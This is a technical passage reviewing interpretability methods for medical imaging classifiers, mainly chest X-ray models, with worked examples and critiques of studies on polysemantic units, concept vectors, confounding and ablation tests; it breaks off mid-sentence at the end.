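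For EV to be polysemantic, the clavicle and the fluid would each have to activate it without the other. Nearly every frontal film shows a right clavicle, so nobody can test EV's response to fluid on films without one. A practical test is to compare EV's activity on films with and without effusion when the patients are in the same position. CheXpert records whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back, as they usually do for a patient in bed, or from back to front. With 400 films, though, the groups could be small. If 150 of the effusion films and 30 of the healthy films were taken from front to back, a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations would be hard to distinguish from noise.

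Chance is another explanation. ET alone classifies 367 of the training films correctly (91.8%) and the full tree classifies 378, so QN, PA, EV and OT together add only 11. The algorithm had 512 kernels to choose from. Suppose one branch of the tree contains 20 films, ten of each class. Even if the kernels were independent and unrelated to effusion, the best of the 512 would have about a 73% chance of sorting at least 17 of the 20 correctly. Pruning the tree reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

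Two of the three discarded kernels have the same label, which counts against pure chance. Ngan and colleagues could label 99 of the 512 kernels. If these were spread evenly over the nine regions, three kernels picked at random from the 512 would include two from the same region only about 1% of the time. Position is therefore the best guess for EV and OT, although the evidence is weak and the labelled kernels may not be evenly spread.

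When only the 99 labelled kernels were left on, the network was 94.3% accurate. With only the other 413 on, it was 93.0% accurate, so the kernels without a label also carry plenty of information about effusion. With only the kernels for the heart, the upper mediastinum and the two hila, accuracy was 92.0%. With only those for the clavicles and the costophrenic angles, it was 54.8%, barely better than guessing.

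That last result is surprising because the costophrenic angles, where the diaphragm meets the ribs, are where a small effusion usually shows first on an upright film. The kernels labelled with that region may not respond to the blunting of the angle, or the labels may be unreliable, since the region-finding model had trouble locating the angles. Setting most of the layer to zero may also have lowered the accuracy, because it gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The test switches the clavicle kernels on or off as part of a group, so it doesn't show what EV or OT does alone.

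### Concept activation vectors

A search that returns a short list of units can miss a concept spread across many units. A concept activation vector (CAV) instead represents the concept as a direction in activation space. For pacemakers, a researcher trains a linear probe on the activations to separate films with and without a pacemaker, and the probe's weights, *h*, are the CAV. The score *h* · *a* measures how strongly a film with activations *a* matches the concept.

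Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) then checks whether the output depends on that direction. It computes

$$S(x)=\nabla_a f(a(x))\cdot h$$

which is positive if a small step along *h* would raise the model's output. The TCAV score is the share of films for which *S* is positive, and a score near 0.5 suggests that the direction has no consistent effect. In the last layer of CheXNet, the effect of a step along *h* has the same sign for every film because the output is a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid. The score there can only be 0 or 1 (unless the direction has no effect at all), so the test is more informative in earlier layers.

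The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes applying TCAV to a model that grades eye damage from diabetes. For some grades, TCAV correctly identified the signs that doctors use, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The survey also notes that concept-based methods remain little explored in medical imaging.

CAVs have the same weakness as other probes, since a large weight may belong to a unit that only cancels noise. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, describe an alternative called a Pattern-CAV, which uses the covariance between each unit and the label:

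$$h_k=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_k,t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

Here *t* is 1 on films with the concept and 0 on the rest, so *h<sub>k</sub>* is unit *k*'s average on films with the concept minus its average on films without it. The fluid unit that had a large weight in the earlier probe for sex would get a weight of zero in a Pattern-CAV for sex. However, the method does not correct for confounding. If pacemaker patients have larger hearts, a unit that responds only to heart size will get a positive weight in the Pattern-CAV for pacemakers.

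### Pacemakers and brightness

Pahde and colleagues compared single units with CAVs on chest X-rays from CheXpert, skin photographs and images of the digestive tract. The chest models predict cardiomegaly from 28,878 films labelled for pacemakers, which are more common on the films with cardiomegaly. For a second experiment, the researchers trained models on a version of the chest data in which they had brightened 10% of the cardiomegaly films, making brightness a false clue to the disease.

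*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* then measured how well a unit or a CAV could pick out the films with a pacemaker or added brightness. It used validation films to choose the best unit in each layer, then tested that unit on new films. Each pair of numbers in the table, taken from the paper's appendix, gives the AUC and then the average precision, which is high only if nearly all the top-ranked films show the concept.

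| Model and layer | Pacemaker, best unit | Pacemaker, CAV | Brightness, best unit | Brightness, CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, layer 4 | 0.64, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.16 | 0.56, 0.04 | 1.00, 0.97 |
| VGG-16, layer 10 | 0.91, 0.52 | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.82, 0.12 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| VGG-16, layer 13 | 0.79, 0.41 | 0.96, 0.82 | 0.97, 0.47 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, block 3 | 0.94, 0.20 | 0.97, 0.83 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 1.00 |
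| ResNet-50, block 4 | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.77 | 0.96, 0.90 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, last layer | 0.67, 0.15 | 0.86, 0.47 | 0.96, 0.77 | 1.00, 1.00 |

CAVs usually did better than single units, especially for brightness, which affects the whole film. The exception is the last block of the ResNet-50, where one unit detected pacemakers more reliably than the CAV did. The best direction can't be worse than the best unit, because a direction can put all its weight on one unit, so the CAV's lower score must come from how it was fitted. Perhaps there were too few pacemaker films to fit its roughly 2,000 weights. The unit's score is unlikely to be due to lucky selection, since the test films weren't used to choose it.

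Average precision can also help detect mixing. In an invented test set of 1,000 films, 50 of them with a pacemaker, an AUC of 0.94 means that a pacemaker film ranks, on average, below 57 films without one. Something other than a pacemaker is activating the unit strongly on those films. The best unit in block 3, with an AUC of 0.94 but an average precision of only 0.20, is therefore a candidate for mixing. It could instead be a unit for something that often accompanies pacemakers, such as an enlarged heart. In block 4, the average precision of 0.95 makes it unlikely that a second concept activates the unit as strongly as a pacemaker does, although one could still activate it more weakly.

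Another candidate is unit 436 in the tenth convolutional layer of the VGG-16. Pahde and colleagues grouped the cardiomegaly films by the units that contributed most to the prediction. No group clearly corresponded to pacemakers, but unit 436 was important in most of them, and its example images seemed to focus on pacemakers and similar objects. If it also contributes on films with no device, it may respond to part of the heart as well as to metal. Checking this would require measuring its activity on films with large hearts and no devices, and on films with pacemakers and normal hearts.

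Removing a direction can also show whether it contains only one concept. The ResNet-50 trained on the partly brightened data was 81% accurate on ordinary films and 44% accurate when the researchers brightened every test film. Subtracting the brightness direction from the activations raised accuracy on brightened films to 76% but lowered it on ordinary films to 72%. For the VGG-16, the same correction raised accuracy on brightened films from 53% to 78% and lowered it on ordinary films from 83% to 77%. Pahde and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on ordinary films collateral damage and attribute it to the removal of related directions that the model needs. When they corrected only films that met a condition, such as appearing to contain the artefact, accuracy on ordinary films did not fall in either model.

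A direction can identify brightened X-rays almost perfectly and still overlap with evidence of disease. Pahde and colleagues suggest that SAE features might separate brightening from disease better, but they did not test any.

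## Testing a unit's activations for more than one concept

Unit 436 in the VGG-16 is still only a candidate for mixing. Testing a candidate requires examining how its activity varies between X-rays. One approach, which needs no labels, is to collect the images that activate the unit most and check whether they fall into separate groups. The other is to compare the unit's activity across groups of labelled patients, which takes more work but can distinguish polysemantic, confounded and conjunctive units.

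### Clustering the top images

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* crops each of a unit's top images to the part that drives the unit, then converts the crops to embeddings with a general image model such as CLIP or DINOv2. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, splits the embeddings into two groups so that each embedding lies close to its group's average. If *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the sums of the embeddings in the two groups, the polysemanticity score is

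$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1-\frac{s_1\cdot s_2}{\lVert s_1\rVert\,\lVert s_2\rVert}$$

The score is 0 if the two sums point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart and 1 if they are at right angles. The general formula allows more than two clusters, but the experiments always use two.

The researchers checked the score against human judgement. Participants recruited online looked at the 20 image patches that most activated a unit in a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and reported whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. Some questions had known answers, because their patches came from either one clear unit or a mix of two units. The researchers discarded the answers of people who did badly on these questions, leaving 85 of 108 sets. The scores in the study had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements, and the two-cluster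 score did better than a simpler measure of how alike the images were.

The participants judged the same pictures that the score uses, so the agreement shows that the score tracks visible variety, but not that each theme activates the unit on its own. Most people can tell a dog from a maze, but a chest X-ray version of the study would need radiologists to judge the images.

K-means also returns two clusters whether or not the images form two groups. Suppose a unit responds to only one thing, and the embeddings of its images share a component of length 1 but vary along one other direction, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. K-means cuts the bell curve in half. The averages of the two halves lie 0.4 to either side of the centre, which gives a score of 0.28. On chest films, the variation could simply be in patient size. A score should therefore be compared with a reference,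 such as the scores of units already known to respond to one thing.

The choice of measure can change whether narrow networks appear more polysemantic than wide ones. SemanticLens gives narrow networks such as ResNet-18 higher polysemanticity scores, as superposition would predict. *PURE*, from the same research group, measures how much farther apart images are between clusters than within them. On that measure, a ResNet-34 with 512 units in the layer looked, if anything, less polysemantic than a ResNet-101 with 2,048.

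The medical test in the SemanticLens study used skin photographs, not X-rays. The model was a VGG-16 that separates melanoma from other skin lesions. The researchers searched it for units matching written descriptions and found units for a measuring scale (unit 403), a blue plaster (unit 508) and red skin (unit 272). The experiment used the method's search and labels but did not test its polysemanticity score. After the researchers removed 40 of the layer's 512 units, the model still reacted strongly to an added red tint, which lowered its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. One possible reason is that units labelled with other concepts also responded to redness, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

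### Grouping images by what activated the unit

PURE uses k-means too, but it groups images by the lower-layer units that produced the activation. For each of the 100 images that most activate unit *k*, it computes a contribution from every unit *i* in the layer below:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here *A<sub>i</sub>* is the activity of the lower unit, and the derivative is how fast unit *k*'s activity rises as *A<sub>i</sub>* rises. If a lower unit for fluid has an activity of 2 and the derivative is 0.5, its contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The method assumes that each concept activates unit *k* through different lower units. A unit that mixes fluid and pacemakers should then have one cluster of films with large contributions from fluid units and another with large contributions from metal units.

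All the PURE results come from ResNets trained on ImageNet. In a ResNet-50, PURE separated one unit's images into dogs and mazes and another's into printed letters and orcas. Its clusters were better separated, as measured with CLIP, than those from an earlier method that groups images by the activity of the whole layer, which responds to everything in the picture. Unit 1028, for example, responds to vegetation on the horizon, but the earlier method measured its images as dissimilar when some contained aeroplanes and others boats.

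PURE's appendix also describes failures. Unit 1177 seemed to respond to three things, which two clusters could not separate. Unit 271 seemed to respond to triangular shapes, but CLIP put its images of toy windmills and dogs' ears in different groups. The images for a chest unit that responds to thin lines could be split in the same way, since a catheter and the edge of a collapsed lung can both appear as thin lines. For units 614 and 1055, many images came from a single class and were so alike that they formed their own cluster. Repeat films of one patient could also form their own cluster in MIMIC-CXR, which has nearly six images per patient, so using only one film from each patient would be safer.

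Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use class labels instead of clusters. They look for a unit that matters to the output for two classes, then average the contributions it receives from the layer below over the images of each class. If the two averages have a cosine similarity below 0.5, they call the unit polysemantic. For example, unit 1660 in a ResNet-50 matters for both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two averages had a similarity of 0.47. As a check, they split each polysemantic unit into two and removed from each half the incoming connections that matter mainly to the other class. Both halves kept the connections not tied to either class. On average, the halves had 114% and 125% of the original unit's activity for their own class and little for the other.

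### Why this is harder on chest films

Hesse and colleagues' method assumes that mixed concepts rarely appear in the same image. This is usually true of clocks and cauliflowers, but effusions and devices often appear together. Suppose a chest unit receives effusion through one lower unit and devices through another, and each contributes 1 when present. If the two were independent in CheXpert, 56% of the effusion films would also show a device and 40% of the device films would also show an effusion. The average contributions would be (1, 0.56) for effusion films and (0.40, 1) for device films, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. The method would classify the unit as unmixed even though effusion and devices reach it through separate lower units. Using only films with exactly one of the two labels would lower the similarity to 0.

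Clustering the top images has the same weakness, to a greater degree. If two unrelated objects each appear in 1% of 50,000 photographs, about 5 photographs show both and 990 show only one. If a unit adds its responses to the two objects, its top 100 images will include the 5 with both and 95 with only one, which is enough to reveal two groups. In CheXpert, tens of thousands of films would show both an effusion and a device. These would fill the top 100, so clustering would find no separate groups, whether it used the films' appearance or the contributions from lower layers.

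A weaker second concept may not reach the top 100, as with Network Dissection's threshold. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that in language models, a neuron's activations for different concepts often fall in ranges with little overlap. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), also on language models, allows several descriptions for each feature. It found several concepts in one feature that earlier work had labelled with only one.

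Age and sex are even harder to detect. K-means tends to split embeddings where they vary most, and in the disease model of Glocker and colleagues, the information about sex lay outside the four main directions of variation. A probe may therefore be able to predict a patient's sex or age from the embedding even when the films don't cluster by either. Checking the ages of the patients in the top 100 films doesn't show whether the unit responds to age itself, because age and disease are correlated.

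### A stratified test on 1,000 invented films

Comparing older and younger patients who have the same disease status avoids this problem. For example, in an invented set of 1,000 films, one per patient, 200 of the 400 older patients and 120 of the 600 younger patients have an effusion. The table gives the differences in average activity for five invented units. The first three comparisons are older patients minus younger ones, and the last is younger patients with an effusion minus younger patients without one.

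| Unit and its output | Age: all films | Age: effusion | Age: no effusion | Effusion: younger patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded: 1 for effusion, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Polysemantic: 0.6 for effusion plus 0.4 for older age | 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Polysemantic: 1 for either or both | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conjunctive: 1 only for both | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Age only: 1 for older age | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

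All five units are more active overall in older patients, including the one that responds only to effusion. That unit's difference of 0.30 arises because effusion is more common in older patients (50% against 20%). The same imbalance inflates the first polysemantic unit's difference of 0.58. Only 0.4 of that is a response to age, and the other 0.18 is the unit's response to effusion (0.6) multiplied by the difference in prevalence (0.3).

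The last two columns are enough to identify the kind of unit. Both use younger patients without an effusion as the baseline; one changes only age and the other only effusion. A polysemantic unit is more active than at baseline in both comparisons. The confounded unit is more active only with effusion, the age unit only with age, and the conjunctive unit with neither. The column for patients with an effusion would be misleading by itself, because effusion already raises the second polysemantic unit to its maximum, so it shows no difference by age there.

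Real activations also vary for reasons unrelated to age or effusion. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% margins of error for the last two columns are about ±0.08 and ±0.10. Responses of 0.4 and 0.6 would be easy to detect with 1,000 films.

Labelling errors are a more serious problem than noise. Suppose the software misses one effusion in ten, and patients without the label are counted as healthy. The "no effusion" group then contains 20 hidden effusions among 220 older patients (9.1%) and 12 among 492 younger ones (2.4%). The confounded unit's activation would be 0.07 higher in the older group (p ≈ 0.001), although the unit doesn't respond to age. Adding more films would lower the p-value but wouldn't correct the error. Studies should report the size of the difference as well as its p-value, and compare it with what plausible label errors could produce.

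Differences in severity can also make a unit look conjunctive when it isn't. Suppose a unit's output is proportional to the amount of fluid, and older patients with an effusion tend to have more of it. The output would differ by age among films with an effusion but not among the rest, as it would for a conjunctive unit. As with heart size and coordinate 950, it is better to match patients on a measurement, here the amount of fluid, than on a label.

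Besides age and effusion, a researcher might also match on devices, cardiomegaly, edema, sex and whether the X-rays passed from front to back. With effusion, that makes six yes-or-no variables and 64 groups. A set of 1,000 films would average about 16 per group, and many groups would have no patients to compare.

### Partial correlation

Partial correlation avoids dividing the films into so many groups. It measures how strongly two quantities are related after subtracting from each what a third quantity predicts. For a unit's activity *z*, age *a* and effusion *e*,

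$$r_{za\cdot e}=\frac{r_{za}-r_{ze}\,r_{ae}}{\sqrt{1-r_{ze}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{ae}^2}}$$

where each *r* on the right is an ordinary correlation. In the invented films, age and effusion have a correlation of 0.32. With the same noise of 0.5 added to each unit:

| Unit | Correlation with age | After controlling for effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.21 | 0 |
| Polysemantic (0.6 and 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
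| Conjunctive | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The method correctly clears the confounded unit. It barely distinguishes the other two, because it averages over patients with and without an effusion and so loses the pattern that separates them. A regression with a product term recovers it:

$$z=\beta_0+\beta_1 e+\beta_2 a+\beta_3\,e\,a$$

The weights β<sub>1</sub>, β<sub>2</sub> and β<sub>3</sub> are 1, 0 and 0 for the confounded unit; 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for the first polysemantic unit; 0, 0 and 1 for the conjunctive unit; and 1, 1 and −1 for the "either or both" unit. The same equation can include devices, sex and the other variables without splitting the films into 64 groups, but the regression then assumes that their effects are additive.

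Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GeoSAE*, used partial correlation on brain MRI. Age causes a similar problem there because ageing and Alzheimer's disease both shrink the brain, and Alzheimer's is more common in older people. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each layer of a transformer for brain scans and tested the SAE's features, not the transformer's own units. The data were 13,218 scans of 1,974 people. They correlated each feature with diagnosis, sex, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's (APOE4) and five other illnesses or risk factors, controlling for age each time. They used rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few extreme activations.

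In the layer they studied most closely, 161 features were ever active, and they assigned seven to Alzheimer's disease and thirteen to other illnesses. The seven predicted which patients with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's with an AUC of 0.720, while the thirteen scored 0.507, no better than guessing. This difference supports the labels, but the diagnoses used to assign them came from the same collection of patients as the prediction test.

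Nerrise and colleagues describe what happens without the age correction in two ways that seem to conflict. They say that nearly every feature looks related to Alzheimer's, but also that no feature receives an Alzheimer's label, because every feature correlates more strongly with age than with diagnosis. Both descriptions can be true if each feature can have only one label, because a feature that clearly correlates with diagnosis will still be labeled "age" if its correlation with age is stronger.

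The one-label rule also hides mixing. Each feature gets the category with its strongest significant partial correlation, so a feature with correlations of 0.20 for diagnosis and 0.19 for sex counts only as an Alzheimer's feature. As with Network Dissection, publishing all the values would be a simple improvement. A test for mixing would also have to control for disease when checking whether a feature responds to age, because controlling for age shows only whether the feature responds to disease beyond its link with age.

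### The entropy of a unit's correlations

Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, summarise a unit's correlations with the 14 CheXpert labels in one number. If ρ<sub>*j*</sub> is the unit's correlation with label *j*, they turn the correlations into shares that add up to 1 and compute the entropy of the shares:

$$p_j=\frac{|\rho_j|}{\sum_k|\rho_k|},\qquad H=-\sum_{j=1}^{14}p_j\log_2 p_j$$

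The entropy of a unit's correlations with the 14 labels is 0 if the unit correlates with only one label, 1 bit if it correlates equally with two, and about 3.81 bits (log<sub>2</sub>(14)) if it correlates equally with all 14. Renzulli and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign that a unit has one meaning, and use the average over all units to choose between sparse autoencoders. Theirs averaged 2.25 bits, compared with 2.38 for the original MedCLIP coordinates.

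Correlated labels can make the score badly wrong for an individual unit. Suppose a unit follows the effusion label perfectly, and effusion has a correlation of 0.3 with three other labels, such as edema and support devices, and 0.1 with the remaining ten. The unit has the same correlations, so its entropy is 3.22 bits. A unit that responds equally to two unrelated findings, and correlates with nothing else, has an entropy of 1 bit, so the score makes the pure unit look far more mixed than the polysemantic one. One of the 14 labels, "No Finding", is negatively correlated with every disease. Because the formula ignores the sign, this label adds some entropy even for a perfect detector of one disease.

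Weak responses also raise the score. Renzulli and colleagues computed their correlations on a set with 200 images for each of 14 labels, or 2,800 images if none appears under two labels. In a sample that size, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of about 0.015, positive or negative. If a unit responds to one label with a correlation of 0.7, chance correlations with the other 13 bring its entropy to about 1.5 bits. If the correlation is only 0.1, the entropy is about 3.1 bits, although the unit still responds to no other label. A unit that responds to none of the labels would average about 3.4 bits.

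The score also misses anything without a label. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to effusion and age, and age is unrelated to all 14 labels. The response to age adds variation that the labels don't explain, so it shrinks all 14 correlations by the same factor. The shares don't change, and apart from chance correlations the unit has the same entropy as one that responds only to effusion. When age is related to the labels, the entropy can change, but nobody could tell from the score that age was the reason. "Support Devices" is one of the labels, so the score does count a response to devices, but a unit that responds to drains and one that responds to pacemakers may score alike.

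Renzulli and colleagues use the score to compare two sets of units on the same images and labels, where some of these faults matter less. A single unit is better examined by looking at the 14 correlations themselves, or by fitting a regression with all the labels at once, so that a unit that detects effusion isn't also counted as detecting edema.

### Testing a thousand units at once

A DenseNet-121 has 1,024 units in its embedding, and checking each against 14 labels takes 14,336 tests. If no unit responded to any label, a 5% significance level would still produce about 717 false positives. These errors especially distort claims of mixing, because a unit that responds to only one label is still tested against the 13 others. If those tests are independent, 49% of such units will appear to respond to at least one extra label.

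The usual remedy, which Nerrise and colleagues applied, is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive results that are false. The standard procedure sorts all *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where *q* is the acceptable share, usually 5%. It then accepts that result and every result before it.

Even this procedure can misidentify polysemantic units. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, each with one strong response to one label and no others. The procedure finds the 1,000 real responses and lets through about 50 false ones, which meets the 5% target. But the false responses give roughly 50 units a second concept, so every unit it labels polysemantic actually responds to only one label. A better procedure treats each pair of concepts in each unit as one claim. It takes the larger of the two p-values,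 so that both responses have to be convincing, and then applies the correction to those values. With 14 labels there are 91 pairs, or 93,184 claims for a layer of 1,024 units, so only fairly strong second responses will pass.

These calculations assume that the films are independent, but repeat films of one patient are not. Suppose each patient has six films, and a unit's activations on any two films of the same patient have a correlation of 0.6. For an attribute such as sex, which is the same on all six, the true standard error is twice the value from the usual formula. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would give them about 33% of the time. Using one film per patient fixes this, as does a formula that accounts for the grouping of films by patient.

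Researchers should pick the most promising unit using one group of patients and test it on another. Among 1,024 units that have nothing to do with age, the largest difference between older and younger patients will typically be about 3.2 standard errors, which looks convincing by itself, but the expected difference on new patients is zero. Dividing the films at random would put the same people in both halves, so a chance pattern in the first half could reappear in the second. Nerrise and colleagues kept each person's scans together when they divided their data. Ideally, neither group should include patients from the classifier's training set, since a network can respond differently to films it was trained on.

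A harder test is to use patients from another hospital. Nerrise and colleagues applied their trained autoencoder to an Australian collection without retraining it, and recomputed each feature's correlation with diagnosis, controlling for age. The old and new values had a correlation of 0.89 across features. Chance is unlikely to explain this, but a confounder shared by both collections could. On chest films, a unit that responds only to drains would probably look like a pneumothorax unit in any hospital that treats pneumothorax with drains.

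## Changing the image or the unit to test what drives what

Comparing existing films can't fully separate a unit's response to a drain from its response to the pneumothorax the drain treats. A researcher can instead edit the drain out of a film, leave the lung unchanged and check whether the unit's activity falls. Both versions show the same patient, so age, build and severity can't explain a difference.

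Another experiment changes the unit instead of the film. Setting the unit to zero and recomputing the prediction shows whether later layers use it, but not what made it active. In the last layer of a model like CheXNet, zeroing unit *k* lowers the pre-sigmoid score for finding *c* by exactly *w<sub>c,k</sub> z<sub>k</sub>*, whatever produced *z<sub>k</sub>*. The table shows three invented units. The film in the last column has a drain and clear lungs.

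| Unit | Response to an added drain | Response to an added pneumothorax | Change in pneumothorax score when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, weight 1.5 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Drains only, weight 1.5 | +0.8 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Mixed, weight 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |

Only the image edits distinguish the mixed units from the drain unit, and only ablation shows that the classifier does not use one of the mixed units. A researcher can also combine the experiments, as in mediation analysis, by adding a drain to the film and then restoring one unit to the value it had before the edit. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to a whole layer, blending in the activations that the model produces when the gender in the prompt is reversed.

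The measured effect of changing a unit also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a unit with weight 1.5 averages 0.8 and reaches 1.0 on a particular film. Setting it to zero lowers the score by 1.5, while setting it to its average lowers the score by 0.3. Most of the 1.5 drop comes from removing activity that the unit shows on nearly every film.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, used a score to pick out candidate units and then edited images to test them. They worked with photographs, not X-rays: the model was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the images came from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller collection. For each unit, they take the 50 image patches that activate it most, convert them to CLIP embeddings and split them into two to five clusters with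 k-means. The index has three components:

- *S* measures how well separated the clusters are. For each patch, let *a* be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. *S* is the average of (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), using the number of clusters that makes it highest.
- *Q* measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images. It is 2*I*(*y*; *l*)/(*H*(*y*) + *H*(*l*)), where *I* is the information that the class labels *y* and the cluster assignments *l* share, and *H* is entropy. It runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match).
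- *D* measures how clearly each cluster can be named. It is the cluster's similarity to its best-matching text prompt minus its similarity to the second-best, averaged over the clusters.

These scores can be above zero by chance. If all 50 patches come from different classes and k-means puts 25 in each of two clusters, *Q* is 0.30 however the patches are divided. Gupta and Kumar therefore recompute each component on 20 randomised versions of the data. If these have mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the calibrated component is

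$$\hat{Q}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{Q-\mu_Q}{s_Q+\epsilon}\right),\qquad \text{PSI}=\hat{S}\,\hat{Q}\,\hat{D}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For *Q*, the randomised versions shuffle the cluster assignments. In the example, every shuffle also gives 0.30, so the calibrated value is 0.5, the value for pure chance. A unit at chance on all three components has an index of 0.125.

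In the paper's table, the index separated real units from randomised ones with an AUC of 0.987 in the network's last block and 0.940 in the block before. The paper's text, however, gives 0.599 for the last block. Units in the last block generally scored higher. One high-scoring unit, 1680, had a cluster of column-like structures and a cluster of foliage. Unit 1721, which responded consistently to dog faces, scored lower.

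The calibration of *S* doesn't work as described. Its randomised versions rotate all the embeddings together, which leaves every distance unchanged. The clusters should therefore stay just as well separated, and every unit should score about 0.5. Yet *S* separated real from randomised units perfectly, so something other than the rotation must have produced the difference. *D* never compares the clusters with each other, so two clusters of dog faces that both clearly match "dog" could score as high as a cluster of dogs and a cluster of cars.

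The ranking of units was also unstable. Rankings based on 40 patches per unit correlated at only about 0.42 with those based on 50, and *D* scores from two text models correlated at 0.21. The index is best treated as a rough screen. *Q* would also need changing for chest films, because one film can have several labels.

### Patch swaps

Gupta and Kumar then chose ten high-scoring units from the last block. In each image, they replaced the patch that most activated the unit and measured the change.

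| Edit | Change in the unit's activation |
|---|---|
| Insert a patch from the same cluster | +0.15 on average |
| Insert a patch from the unit's other cluster | Decrease |
| Insert a patch from an unrelated unit | Decrease |
| Insert a patch from the same cluster somewhere else | About 0 at the original position |
| Alter a different part of the image | No similar increase |

The increase for patches from the same cluster was significantly larger than the change in any control (p < 0.05). This is good evidence that the patch's content raises the unit's activation, rather than the editing itself.

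The patch-swapping result is weaker evidence of polysemanticity. If a unit responds to both columns and foliage, a patch of foliage should activate it strongly even in a picture of columns, but swapping in patches from the other cluster lowered the activation. Perhaps the surroundings matter, and the network does not detect foliage in the middle of a building. Each swap also replaces the patch that activates the unit most, so the new patch can activate the unit well above its resting level and still count as a decrease.

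Starting from images that show neither concept would avoid this. A researcher could paste a pacemaker onto a chest film with clear lungs and no devices, then add the blunted angle of an effusion to a fresh copy of the same film. A mixed unit should respond to each edit. Pasting ordinary tissue in the same places would check whether the unit responds to the edges of the pasted patch.

### The corner-text head L8H10

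Text stamped in a corner is one of the easiest things to remove from a chest film. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for attention heads that respond to such text in ViT-Base/16, a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs. The model divides an image into 196 patches and has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. For each head, they examined how much weight it gives each patch when it gathers information into a summary of the whole image, with the weights adding up to about 1.

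On one film with "D CLINO" stamped in the top left corner, head L8H10 (layer 8, head 10) gave a single corner patch an attention weight of 0.346. Evenly spread attention would have given it 0.0051, and the highest weight for any other head was 0.124. Muhumuza and Kalenzi then compared the average weight in the top left corner (nine patches) with the average in a central region covering the lungs (36 patches). They called a film "spurious" if the corner average was more than twice the central average.

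| Films | Spurious | Average ratio, spurious films | Average ratio, other films |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 collection | 123 of 200 (62%) | 57.5 | 0.77 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 158 of 200 (79%) | 34.9 | 0.92 |

The ratios look very large partly because the head gives the lungs very little weight on some films. On the spurious COVID-19 films, the corner patches had an average weight of 0.0164, so all nine together received about 15% of the head's attention. The paper also reports that the two groups differ in this ratio (p < 0.0001), but the groups were defined by this ratio, so a difference was guaranteed.

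The edits to the films are better evidence. Covering the corner with a grey square raised attention to the lungs, but also to the corner, because the square stood out. Muhumuza and Kalenzi therefore used inpainting, which fills the corner with texture from its surroundings. Attention to the corner fell on 158 of the 200 COVID-19 films (the NIH set also happens to have 158 spurious films). Attention to the lungs rose 1.52-fold on the spurious films and stayed about the same (0.99-fold) on the others.

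The head was therefore attending to something in the corner, though not necessarily to text. Spurious films had more local contrast there, and a head that responds to any high-contrast detail in the corner would react the same way to inpainting. Attention to the lungs was also bound to increase somewhat, because attention that leaves the corner has to go elsewhere.

The same search found heads that attend to the corner in two other vision transformers, DeiT-Base (on 88% of the COVID-19 films) and ViT-Large/16 (on 80%). The original model had learned from photographs and had no chest X-ray labels to associate with the text, so its attention to the corner can't have started as a diagnostic shortcut, though a classifier built on it could later use it as one.

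### Redundancy or irrelevance

Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested whether predictions depend on L8H10 by ablating it in two separately fine-tuned chest classifiers. In the one trained on CheXpert, the predicted label changed on 4.9% of spurious films and 5.2% of the others (p = 0.340). In the other, a pneumonia classifier, the label changed on one film in 200 (p = 0.435). When they removed L8H10, L7H2 and L9H3 together from the CheXpert model, the label changed on 9.8% of spurious films and 11.7% of the others (p = 0.532).

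They conclude that many components carry the text signal, so removing a few has no specific effect. This is possible. For example, if two heads each send a signal of 1 when text is present, and a later layer passes on the larger of the two, removing either head changes nothing. But removing a head also changes nothing if later layers don't use its output, and the ablation results are consistent with both explanations. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose L7H2 and L9H3 because the heads' attention was focused, and did not show that either attends to text, so the test with three heads may not have removed more of the text signal.

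Attention weights alone don't show how much a patch affects the classifier's output. An attention head multiplies each patch's weight by a vector computed from that patch, then sums the results. A corner patch can have a large weight but little effect if its vector is small or later layers don't respond to the vector's direction.

The missing experiment is to remove the text and watch the classifier's prediction. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had both inpainted films and chest classifiers but don't report combining them. The two tests together would be much more informative:

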